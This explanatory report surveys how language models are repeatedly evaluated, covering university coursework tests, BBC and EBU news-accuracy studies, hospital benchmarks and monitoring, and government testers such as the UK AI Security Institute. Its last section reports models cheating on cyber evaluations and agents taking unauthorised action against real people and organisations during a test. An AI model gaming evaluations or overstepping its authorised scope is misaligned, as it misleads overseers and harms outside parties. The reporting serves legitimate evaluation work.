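In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, nine academics at seven Australian universities tested whether it could do their students' coursework. Their paper, *ChatGPT versus engineering education assessment* (Nikolic, Daniel and colleagues, 2023), covered ten subjects, including first-year physics and programming, electrical power, workplace communication and research methods. The same nine academics repeated the study in February and March 2024 with the free versions of ChatGPT-3.5, Copilot and Gemini, and the paid ChatGPT-4, which they also tried with add-ons for mathematics and literature searches.

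Each subject's coordinator, who had designed its assessments, tested every task in the official outline. They first pasted the question into the tool unchanged. If the answer would pass, they recorded that the prompt needed no changes. Otherwise, they rewrote the prompt and tried again, asking a designated colleague when in doubt, until the answer passed or they decided that it never would. If a rewritten prompt produced a pass, they recorded whether the changes to it were minor or major.

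Tasks with definite answers received a mark. Essays, reports and other work that needs judgement received a pass, a fail or one of a few categories in between. One of these categories was for answers that would pass after the student made a correction, such as replacing an invented reference with a real one. Everyone kept logs in the same format, and the team met afterwards to compare results.

ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well in 2024 as it had in 2023, so most of the change came from the newer tools.

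| Type of work | ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023 | Newer tools in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Online quizzes | Passed almost all | ChatGPT-4 did 24% better on average |
| Calculations | Borderline, with wrong answers but mostly sound working | ChatGPT-4 did 41% better on average |
| Research writing | Failed many tasks and invented references | Could pass with careful prompting |
| Laboratory reports | Could not do the experiment | ChatGPT-4 could turn supplied data into tables and figures |
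| Programming | Did simple exercises but failed the main project | Still failed the main project |
| Reflective writing | Mostly passed | Little change |
| Project reports | Helped with parts | Little change |
| Presentations | Could write a script | Little change |
| Visual evidence, such as screenshots | Failed | Could also build a personal website |

The two averages may be percentage points or relative increases. The quiz figure is probably in percentage points. ChatGPT-3.5 usually scored between 50% and 70% on quizzes and ChatGPT-4 often scored between 80% and 85%, so the midpoint rose by about 22 points, or 38%. The figure for calculations is harder to interpret. The team described the two gains together as a move from a pass to a credit, a grade that often starts at about 65% in Australia. A relative increase of 41% would raise a bare pass of 50% to about 70%, which is a credit, but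 an increase of 41 points would raise it to 91%. Only three subjects set this kind of work, so the average is rather uncertain.

Retesting ChatGPT-3.5 was the best part of the design. The lecturers had a year to get better at writing prompts, and they might also have become more lenient. But either change should have raised ChatGPT-3.5's results too, so neither can explain much of ChatGPT-4's lead. The control isn't perfect, because ChatGPT didn't show users which build they were using, so the team could identify the versions only by date.

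The comparison also mixes a year's progress with the difference between free and paid products. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a student willing to pay could have gotten much of the improvement within weeks of the original tests. Copilot and Gemini, which were free, performed closer to ChatGPT-3.5 on quizzes and calculations.

### Why the passes are hard to compare

The markers knew that a machine had written every answer. The team recognised that this could bias them, so it graded essays and reports only as pass or fail. But this scale can't show an essay improving from barely adequate to excellent, so "little change" in the table could hide a lot of progress.

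Reworking the prompt until the answer passed is a more serious problem. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt, simply because the tool's output varies. After five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1-0.7^5\approx0.83$$

The number of attempts was not fixed, so a persistent lecturer would record more passes than an impatient one. The lecturers also knew what a good answer looked like, while a student who didn't might hand in the first attempt without realizing it would fail. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a knowledgeable, determined person could get from the tools, which matters for exam security, but they overstate what a typical student would get.

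The team also moved some tasks to different categories between the rounds, so the results for a category such as "research writing" may not cover the same tasks in both years. Publishing the 2024 results under both sets of categories would have solved this. Each subject had one coordinator judging it, so differences between subjects could partly reflect how strict the coordinators were.

The study gave teachers practical advice. In 2023, the team had suggested putting figures and tables into questions, since ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't read them, and expected such short-term defences to last 12 to 24 months. A year later, ChatGPT-4 could read simple images, so the team recommended using complex figures for at least another year and supervising important quizzes. It also published a table of the risks for each type of assessment, with short-term and long-term responses. Meanwhile, more of the authors'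 universities had begun using oral examinations when they found signs of cheating.

The nine academics correctly warned that their results would be out of date by publication. OpenAI released GPT-4o while the paper was under review. When the team retried some of the image questions, GPT-4o correctly answered a sample that ChatGPT-4 had got wrong, but it still failed on other complex images. The team does not appear to have published a third round. Its 2024 findings about which assessments are secure are now too old for a university to rely on.

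### Two other university retests

A team in Brazil avoided the problem of changing prompts by using multiple-choice questions. For *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* (2025), Souto, Fernandes and colleagues typed the same 1,041 exam questions into ChatGPT in September 2023 and again between July and September 2024. GPT-4 answered 81.3% correctly and GPT-4o 85.9%.

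GPT-4 got 195 questions wrong and GPT-4o got 147 wrong, a net gain of 48. Both models missed 92 questions, so GPT-4o corrected 103 of GPT-4's mistakes but missed 55 questions that GPT-4 had got right. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance, but it could reflect leaked questions. The exams dated from 2022 and 2023 and were on public websites. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before the exams existed, but GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and may have been trained on them.

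Souto and colleagues then gave three newer models only the 92 questions that both earlier ones had missed. The scores were 53% for o1-preview, 48% for o3 and 36% for o4-mini-high. This saved a lot of typing, but it can't show whether the newer models are better overall, because nobody asked them the other 949 questions. A newer model can miss questions that an earlier one got right, as GPT-4o did 55 times. To save work, a standing assessment should retest a random sample of the old questions, including ones that earlier models got right.

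Two British lecturers, Hunt and Di Miceli, found much less progress. For *Evaluating the performance of 3 large language models*, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to write coursework essays in computer science education and biomedical science in 2024 and again in 2026, and performance was similar in both years. The assistants had trouble keeping to word limits above 1,000 words, and their essays were weak in content and critical argument. Copilot invented the fewest references.

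This result is surprising, given how quickly models improved on other tests over the same two years. Free versions may have lagged behind the best models, or essay marks may be too coarse to show the improvement. The result gives lecturers a reason not to assume that a large benchmark gain will produce an equally large gain in the essays they mark.

### The BBC tests twice

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. It normally blocks AI companies from its website but gave the four assistants access during the test. According to Owen (2025), the BBC told the assistants to use its articles where possible, and BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers. The BBC reported in February 2025 that 51% of the answers had a significant problem. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reported that 13% of the quotations the assistants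 attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's work on generative AI, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy but perhaps not that much.

The BBC retested the same four assistants in May and June 2025 as part of a larger project with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), compares 362 answers from the original test with 237 from the repeat.

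| Significant problem with | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Separating fact from opinion | 12% | 3% |

If the answers were independent, the 14-point overall drop would have a standard error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point drop for accuracy would have a standard error of nearly 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger for both drops, because all four assistants answered the same questions and several could make mistakes on the same difficult story.

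The changes also varied by assistant. Gemini's rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy. Copilot's sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, but Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The number of BBC answers without a direct link to any source fell from 25 to one.

Several things besides the underlying models changed between the rounds. In December 2024, the BBC used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. In 2025, it used the free versions of all four assistants, because most people use those. If paid versions are better, this change would hide some of the improvement.

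The 2025 questions, however, may have been easier. So many broadcasters took part that the organisers had to choose questions further in advance, which left less room for breaking news, and assistants handle fast-moving stories badly. Even ChatGPT, listed as running GPT-4o both times, had probably changed, since OpenAI updated that model repeatedly.

The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the answers the BBC collected improved, but it doesn't show precisely how much the assistants themselves improved. The BBC could have put the 2025 questions to the paid versions as well, and mixed some answers from December 2024 into the 2025 set to check whether the marking had become stricter. Repeating old news questions would not have helped much, because the correct answers can change, as the answer to "Who is the Pope?" did between the rounds.

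### Twenty-two broadcasters and 271 journalists

The larger project involved 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They shared 30 core questions drawn from real searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" The organisers chose questions that as many broadcasters as possible had covered, regardless of difficulty. Broadcasters could add questions about local news.

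Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the four assistants in its own language. Staff started a new chat for each question, began with a request to use their broadcaster's material where possible, and saved the text and links. The organisers then hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 to the local ones. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, context, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions, rating each as "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". A significant accuracy issue, for example, was one that could materially mislead the reader.

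The central team gave the journalists written and video instructions with examples, and told them to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. Each broadcaster then checked every significant problem its journalists had reported, and the central team did a final check. These checks would have removed false alarms but were less likely to catch errors that a journalist had missed.

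Of the answers to the core questions, 45% had at least one significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstated the finding by giving 45% as the rate at which the assistants misrepresent news. The 45% includes answers counted because they had no direct links or left out important background. Only 20% of the answers had a significant accuracy problem, and the four assistants ranged from 18% to 22% on that measure. Gemini's poor result came mostly from its sourcing. Without Gemini, the 45% would have been about 34%.

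The results also varied by question. 47% of the answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. A future round with more questions about breaking news would therefore probably produce worse figures even if the assistants stayed the same.

Comparisons between countries are weaker. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* gives the German broadcaster's own results, with notable flaws in 53% of answers and accuracy problems in 29%. These are higher than the overall figures, but DW's journalists may have marked more strictly. In their method, the broadcasters don't mention having a second journalist mark each answer independently or different newsrooms mark the same answers, so there is no way to tell whether the answers DW marked were worse or its marking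 was stricter.

The journalists who marked the answers found errors that a simple answer key would miss. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France programme as evidence, and a Radio France journalist recognised the joke. Perplexity claimed that Czech law bans surrogacy and cited Czech Radio, but Czech law neither bans nor permits it. ChatGPT said that British police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was quashed. According to the BBC article it cited, they reopened it while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who marked the answer called the mistake unfair to the police.

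Some journalists said that checking a single answer this way could take several hours, partly because the links often didn't support the claims. The journalists were marking products that compete with their employers for readers. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between products, but it couldn't prevent a general bias against AI.

### What happened after the broadcasters' report

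The EBU and BBC turned their examples into a toolkit for developers and the public. It describes a good answer to a news question and lists the common errors. The EBU and its members also pressed European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media. It isn't clear whether the developers changed their assistants because of the findings.

When the report came out in October 2025, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. There is no sign that it has done so. At an event in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU called for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure from 2025. The assistants had changed long before then, and ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before the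 report appeared.

One of the broadcasters, NPR in the United States, has since run a different test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that they asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This test can't serve as another round of the broadcasters' study, because questions about false stories measure something different from ordinary news questions.

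### A fortnight of automated testing

The EBU and BBC acknowledged that, to test more often, they would have to rely less on journalists. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated test. From February 9 to 22, 2026, the researchers' software collected the top 15 articles each day from six BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each with five options. Six AI systems with web search answered all 150 questions in parallel, and a program marked the answers.

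This produced 12,600 marked answers in two weeks, about four times as many as the broadcasters' 271 journalists had marked. The questions were also new every day, so the models could not have trained on them.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4 is too small to mean much, especially since Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions. The five newer systems' daily scores varied by 1 to 3 points, about as much as chance would produce with 150 questions a day, so they give no sign that any of the five changed noticeably during the two weeks.

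Choosing among five options is much easier than writing an answer, so these scores don't contradict the broadcasters' results or show that assistants improved after 2025. With web search turned off, the systems tested still got 51% to 61% right, compared with 20% for random guessing, so they could often work out a likely answer without finding the article. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues also asked the questions without options. Average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, although the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

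Using one scoring rule for every language also avoids differences in how strictly newsrooms grade. The systems averaged 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages, and every system did worst in Hindi. The BBC's Hindi service carries more local news, which is harder for the systems, but the gap remained when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. They think the main cause is that the systems often fail to find the Hindi article and rely on an English source instead.

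In one of their examples, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, while English sources gave 10% to 12%. The program marked the English figure wrong because it didn't match the article. A journalist marking the answer could have checked whether one figure was mistaken or whether they measured different things. A program can also count how often an assistant provides a link, but someone has to read the linked page to judge whether it supports the answer.

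Suzgun and colleagues also used two panels of three model judges. One panel marked the open-ended answers and agreed unanimously on 95% of them. The other, which included older versions of two of the models, chose from eight types of error to explain why a system had gone wrong, and was unanimous in only 55% of cases. Models may therefore be ready to do more of the routine marking than of the diagnosis that developers need to fix faults.

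Ordinary users also make mistakes that neither set of standard questions covers. When Suzgun and colleagues added a subtle false claim to their questions, the systems' scores fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Systems accepted the false claim up to 64% of the time.

Automation made the testing much faster, but the paper still took about three months to appear, compared with more than four for the broadcasters' report. A standing assessment would also have to publish its results automatically to warn people while a fault was still affecting them. Suzgun and colleagues have released their code and data, so a newsroom could run the test again and have its journalists check a sample of the answers.

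## How do hospitals assess a model before and after adopting it?

Patient records are confidential, so most researchers have tested medical models on material that is easier to obtain. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a review by Suhana Bedi and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, examined 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The studies most often tested medical knowledge (44.5%), for example with licensing-exam questions, and diagnosis (19.5%). Only one study (0.2%) tested the assignment of billing codes. Almost all the studies measured accuracy, but only 1.2% checked how well the models estimated their own uncertainty.

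A model can pass a medical exam and still overlook an allergy recorded in 2014, because exam questions present the relevant facts in a tidy paragraph, while real patient records contain abbreviations, contradictions and years of irrelevant notes.

It is hard to tell whether research practice has improved since. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites a January 2026 review of over 500 clinical AI studies. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, and 5% used real clinical data. These figures are so close to those in JAMA that they may come from the same count.

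### How MedHELM tests clinical work

Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft built MedHELM to test models on the everyday work of a health system. It extends HELM, a Stanford project that runs many benchmarks using a common method. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties about a draft list of 98 tasks. The clinicians placed 96.7% of the subcategories under the intended headings, rated the list's coverage 4.21 out of 5, and made 107 comments. The final list has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories. The survey shows that clinicians understood the headings and found few gaps, but not which tasks are most common or most dangerous to get wrong.

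The team then matched 37 benchmarks to the list. Nineteen already existed, five reused older datasets and 13 were new, including 12 based on electronic patient records. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, so a model's score in one of those may depend more on the choice of benchmark than on how well the model does that kind of work.

Fourteen benchmarks are private, partly to protect patients and partly to keep the questions out of training data. Outside researchers can submit a model, which the team runs in its own secure environment. This protects well against leaks, but the private records come from Stanford's health system, so a hospital whose doctors write shorter notes, or write in another language, can't assume it would get the same results.

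Each benchmark combines a piece of text, an instruction, a reference answer and a scoring method. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, the model reads about a 70-year-old man and calculates his HAS-BLED score, which counts risk factors for bleeding. He gets one point each for his age, uncontrolled blood pressure, unstable clotting results and an earlier serious bleed. GPT-4o correctly answered 4, while a small Qwen model answered 3.

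Bedi and colleagues tested nine models, with these results:

| Category | Benchmarks | Example of a task | Models' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 8 | Sorting patients' messages | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Clinical notes | 6 | Writing up a visit | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Decision support | 12 | Listing possible diagnoses | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Medical research | 6 | Analysing trial data | 0.65 to 0.75 |
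| Administration | 5 | Assigning billing codes | 0.53 to 0.63 |

The team concludes that administration is the models' weakest area, perhaps because their training included little such material. But the gap could also come partly from the scoring. Model judges scored all six note-writing benchmarks, while programs compared the answers on all five administrative ones with a fixed key. A note can earn most of the marks despite an omission, but a referral decision is marked either right or wrong.

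### Marking with a jury of models

In MedHELM's first round, programs scored free-text answers by comparing their wording or meaning with a reference answer. They can miss that adding or omitting one word, such as "fever", can change a patient's care. Their scores also barely separated the models. On 10 of the 12 free-text benchmarks, the best and worst of six models were within 0.07 of each other on BERTScore, which compares meaning.

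The published version uses a "jury" of three language models, which rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers from two benchmarks to check the jury's ratings. The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters give identical ratings and around 0 when their ratings are unrelated.

| Compared with clinicians' ratings | Agreement |
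|---|---|
| Jury of three models | 0.47 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 |
| Other clinicians | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L (shared wording) | 0.36 |

Bedi and colleagues emphasise that the jury agreed with clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. But its agreement score was only 0.03 higher than that of BERTScore, the kind of program it replaced. With only 56 answers, the margin of error on each score is far wider than that gap, so the experiment can't establish that the jury is an improvement. The experiment also covered only two of the 13 free-text benchmarks, a limitation the team acknowledges.

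According to HELM's documentation, the jury score is a simple average over all judges and criteria. The sample rubric for discharge summaries has five criteria, including safety, each marked from 0 to 5. A summary with harmful advice could score 0 for safety and 5 for everything else, and still average 4 out of 5. A hospital that uses the jury score should also report safety separately and set a minimum score for it.

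### Why MedHELM's rankings are hard to follow over time

MedHELM ranks models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across the benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini each won 66%, two Claude models 63%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in last place, 23%. Average scores ranged only from 0.68 to 0.77. Win rates are more spread out because a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

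The overall ranking can also hide a serious weakness. On a benchmark that tests writing database queries to support clinical research, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.08 and GPT-4o scored 0.32, although GPT-4o ranked lower overall. A research department that needs such queries should look at that result first, and probably shouldn't rely on either model.

Bedi and colleagues argue that general leaderboards are a poor guide to medical work. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from the 86th percentile on those leaderboards to the 44th on MedHELM, where it ranked sixth of nine models. But the general leaderboards include a different set of models, and a model can drop many percentile points simply because it faces stronger competitors.

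Win rates cause a similar problem when the leaderboard adds new models. Suppose four new models beat DeepSeek R1 on every benchmark. Its win rate would fall from 66% against eight opponents to

$$\frac{8\times0.66}{12}=0.44$$

although none of its answers had changed. In June 2025, DeepSeek R1 led the public leaderboard with 0.663, according to Good Judgment Open (2025), a forecasting site that ran a question on the ranking. By February 5, 2026, GPT-5 was ahead with 0.703 and o4-mini was second with 0.697, as Good Judgment Open (2026) recorded. The 4-point difference between the two leaders doesn't measure progress. To measure it, a hospital would have to compare the models' scores on benchmarks that had stayed the same, and leave out those that had become too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA*, which covers 13 models from a later release, lists the licensing-exam questions as saturated.

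It is uncertain whether there will be many more rounds. HELM's leaderboards were to receive no new evaluations from June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The policy doesn't mention MedHELM, which has continued as a separate software package, with version 0.8.0 released in September. The package is now in the repository of Pacific AI, a company that sells a testing product that uses MedHELM, according to its entry in a health industry directory, CHAI's *Pacific AI*. The developers promise easier installation and want more hospitals to contribute private data, but there will be new results only if someone runs the evaluations.

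### Testing on the hospital's own records

A public ranking can help a hospital choose two or three candidate models. The hospital then needs to test them on its own records, with the instructions and search tools its staff would use. MedHELM's software makes the technical part fairly simple. The hospital supplies a prompt, a spreadsheet of cases with correct answers, and a short file that names the scoring method.

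Most of the work in assessing a model is choosing the cases and deciding what counts as an error. The AI Index describes a benchmark called NOHARM, on which leading models made 11.8 to 14.6 severely harmful recommendations per 100 clinical cases. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of these errors. A reviewer who checks only whether each statement in an answer is true would miss most of them. These figures are for general-purpose models answering open-ended questions, so they don't give the error rate of a tool that only drafts visit notes.

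The number of cases limits what the hospital can conclude. If clinicians find important omissions in 15 of 300 summaries, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. A hospital that won't accept more than 4% would need a larger sample to decide.

In a Chinese expert consensus published in 2025, 35 experts agreed on six recommendations covering how to test language models before clinical use and who should be on the testing team. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate draft statements separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views before they rate again. This makes it harder for one senior person to dominate. The consensus does not show whether hospitals that follow the recommendations choose safer models.

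### Why older monitoring methods don't fit

Hospitals already monitor prediction tools, such as programs that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers train such a tool for one task, on records from a particular group of patients. When the patients change, its predictions usually get worse. The hospital therefore checks whether current patients differ from those in the training data, and compares the tool's warnings with what happened to the patients.

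*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach doesn't work well for general models. Developers didn't train these models for a particular clinical task or group of patients, and hospitals usually don't know what the training data contained, so there is no suitable starting population to compare with today's patients. A model's performance may still change, but the cause is more likely to be a new prompt, outdated medical knowledge, a different setting or an update by the vendor. Hospitals can check a sepsis warning against the patient's later diagnosis, but there is often no later event that shows whether a summary was good.

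Monitoring is also harder when a model has many uses. One model may write discharge summaries, draft visit notes and translate instructions for patients, and staff keep finding new tasks for it. A separate monitoring programme for each use would be expensive and could miss a fault that affects several uses.

### Monitoring an ability across several uses

Kellogg and colleagues propose organising the monitoring around abilities that many tasks share, such as summarising, extracting information, translating and refusing unsafe requests. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three, but too rarely for any one team to see a pattern. The hospital combines the reports and finds that the omissions occur when the input is too long, so it shortens the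 inputs for all three uses.

Combining outputs from different uses could help the control charts described earlier detect smaller increases in errors. Suppose reviewers check 400 outputs a week from each of three uses and normally find an important omission in 2% of them. With three-sigma limits, the alarm threshold is 4.1% for a single use but 3.2% for all 1,200 outputs together.

| Weekly omission rate | Visit notes | Hospital stays | Discharge instructions | Combined | Which chart gives an alarm? |
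|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fault | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | Combined only |
| Fault in one use | 2% | 2% | 5% | 3% | Discharge instructions only |

Combining the results detects the shared fault but hides the one that affects only discharge instructions. A hospital should therefore also keep the separate charts, at least for uses where an error could reach a patient directly. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

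Nobody could keep reading 1,200 outputs every week, so one proposal is to check them at two levels. Model judges and other automatic measures screen the outputs frequently, and people review the flagged cases. As with other grading by models, the reviewers should also read a random sample of the outputs that the judges passed, or they will never see the omissions the judges missed.

Kellogg and colleagues want hospitals to name the people responsible for finding the cause when a fault is detected. They also want hospitals to encourage staff to register tools they have built privately with their own prompts. Finally, they recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. Otherwise the hospital may be unable to switch off a faulty system because too few people can do the work without it.

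The proposal does not specify how often to test or how large a drop should trigger action. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, addresses these practical questions in its *Draft LLM Evaluation and Monitoring Framework v0.2.2*. The framework includes questions about how often a hospital should review each aspect of a model, which decision the review informs and what action should follow. It sorts these aspects into three groups: whether the model still does what it was designed for, its wider impact, and measurable changes.

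Hospitals could combine the two approaches by measuring the omission rate for summaries every week and reviewing once a year whether doctors have begun to use the summaries for decisions they were never meant to support. In November 2025, NHS England still described its framework as a prototype that was likely to change and said it "does not constitute NHS policy". English hospitals could borrow from it but had no duty to follow it.

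### What hospitals have measured so far

Kellogg and colleagues and NHS England offer plans but no results. Evidence from working hospitals is scarcer. According to the systematic review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift. The figure covers all kinds of AI, so the share that monitored language models may have been quite different.

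The same review includes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool that researchers followed for 19 weeks after its introduction. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it, was about 0.70 overall and varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over the period. Repeated results like these would be useful for language models, but this tool had a single task with a clear right answer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on AI tools after their development, found limited direct evidence on live monitoring, mainly from a few studies in wealthy countries, often in radiology.

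Hospitals have mostly published usage figures for language models. Stanford's ChatEHR, which answers questions about patient records, had 23,000 sessions with 1,075 trained users within three months of its wider release, according to Stanford HAI. But heavy use doesn't show that the answers are right, because busy staff may not notice what a summary leaves out. Stanford also reviews every new AI tool under its own framework, FURM, before adopting it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a similar tool to ChatEHR at Duke University's health system. Scout links each claim in an answer to its source in the record, which would make regular spot checks easier because a reviewer could go straight to the cited note.

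Hospitals can't rely on users to report errors. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital piloted with 28 physicians for one month. It then spread to 1,028 users, who held 14,910 conversations over five months. Feedback fell after the pilot, even though many more people were using the system. A hospital that counted complaints could have mistaken the drop for an improvement. Yuksel concludes that automated monitoring has to supplement voluntary reports.

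In *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, Harada (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.4 a fixed set of two-way choices about how to discuss sensitive subjects with patients. A hospital could use the answers as a baseline to detect changes in a system whose vendor doesn't announce updates. But Harada collected the answers on a single day, March 25, 2026, so the study can't show how well the method detects changes or how often it would give false alarms.

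*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) introduces BRIE, which uses a language model to write questions and answers from real patient notes with identifying details removed. Nineteen physicians checked the generator once. A hospital can then run it on new records to make a new test without asking clinicians to write more questions. This would solve much of the problem of leaked and overused questions, but one check may not be enough. If the hospital changes the format of its notes or has to replace the model that writes the questions, the generator may produce more wrong answer keys, which would lower a good assistant's score.

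No hospital appears to have published two comparable rounds of quality scores for a language model in use. A hospital could produce them fairly cheaply with a generator like BRIE if it kept some questions from the first round, had physicians check a sample of the new ones, and ran an old snapshot of the model on both sets of questions.

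## How do government institutes and independent testers organise repeated evaluation?

Government institutes and specialist research groups have retested language models far more often than hospitals have. Most start a round when an important model appears, so the gap between rounds can range from a week to several months.

| Body | Team | Access | What starts a test | Reports | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
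| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers in specialist teams | Early versions from developers, open weights | A major new model | A post per test, plus a trends report | Ministers, security agencies, developers |
| US centre at NIST (CAISI, now CAISSI) | NIST staff, working with other agencies | Voluntary agreements, open weights | Often a leading Chinese model | A report per model | Commerce Department, federal buyers |
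| NIST's ARIA | NIST staff, attackers and ordinary users | Applications that developers submit | A round scheduled by NIST | After a round | Writers of guidelines |
| International network | Evaluators from member governments | Models chosen for each exercise | An agreed joint exercise | After each exercise | The member institutes |
| HELM | Stanford researchers | Public services, open weights | A new model, until June 2026 | Online leaderboards | Researchers |
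| EvalEval Coalition | Researchers from many organisations | Published results | It runs no regular rounds | Papers and shared data | Other evaluators |
| Epoch AI | Its own research staff | New models around their release | A leading new model | Reports and a running index | Researchers, the public |

### The UK's specialist teams

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and it studied more than 30 leading systems in the two years before its first trends report. Its published list of posts shows separate groups for chemistry and biology, human influence, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), among others. Another team handles cyber security. The human influence group studies, for example, how well chatbots persuade people, which a security engineer would be poorly equipped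 to measure.

AISI can download open-weight models, but it depends on developers for early access to the rest. It has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The version it tests early may not be the one that customers get. After publishing its results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. The newer checkpoint did better and became the first model to complete both of the simulated company networks that AISI was then using, so citing only the earlier results would underrate the model.

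AISI usually reports on a single model in a blog post. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations to describe longer-term changes.

Trends are hard to measure partly because results depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. If one round allows each agent a million tokens and the next allows ten million, a higher score could come from the higher limit, a better model, or both. Testers can separate the two effects by rerunning the previous round's best model under the new limit.

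High scores can also come from cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Testers therefore have to read the logs before comparing rounds, since a newer model may score higher only because it is better at finding shortcuts.

Testing can also become dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report, changed its security arrangements and later investigated why the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, had acted this way. Newer models may not be safely contained by a test environment that worked for earlier ones, so evaluators running a standing assessment have to recheck its security as well as its questions.

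### What the simulated company networks revealed

AISI tests whether models can carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

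By July, four publicly released closed-weight models had solved the same network, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two best succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly secured, and its designers had built in a route for an attacker to find. It had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts.

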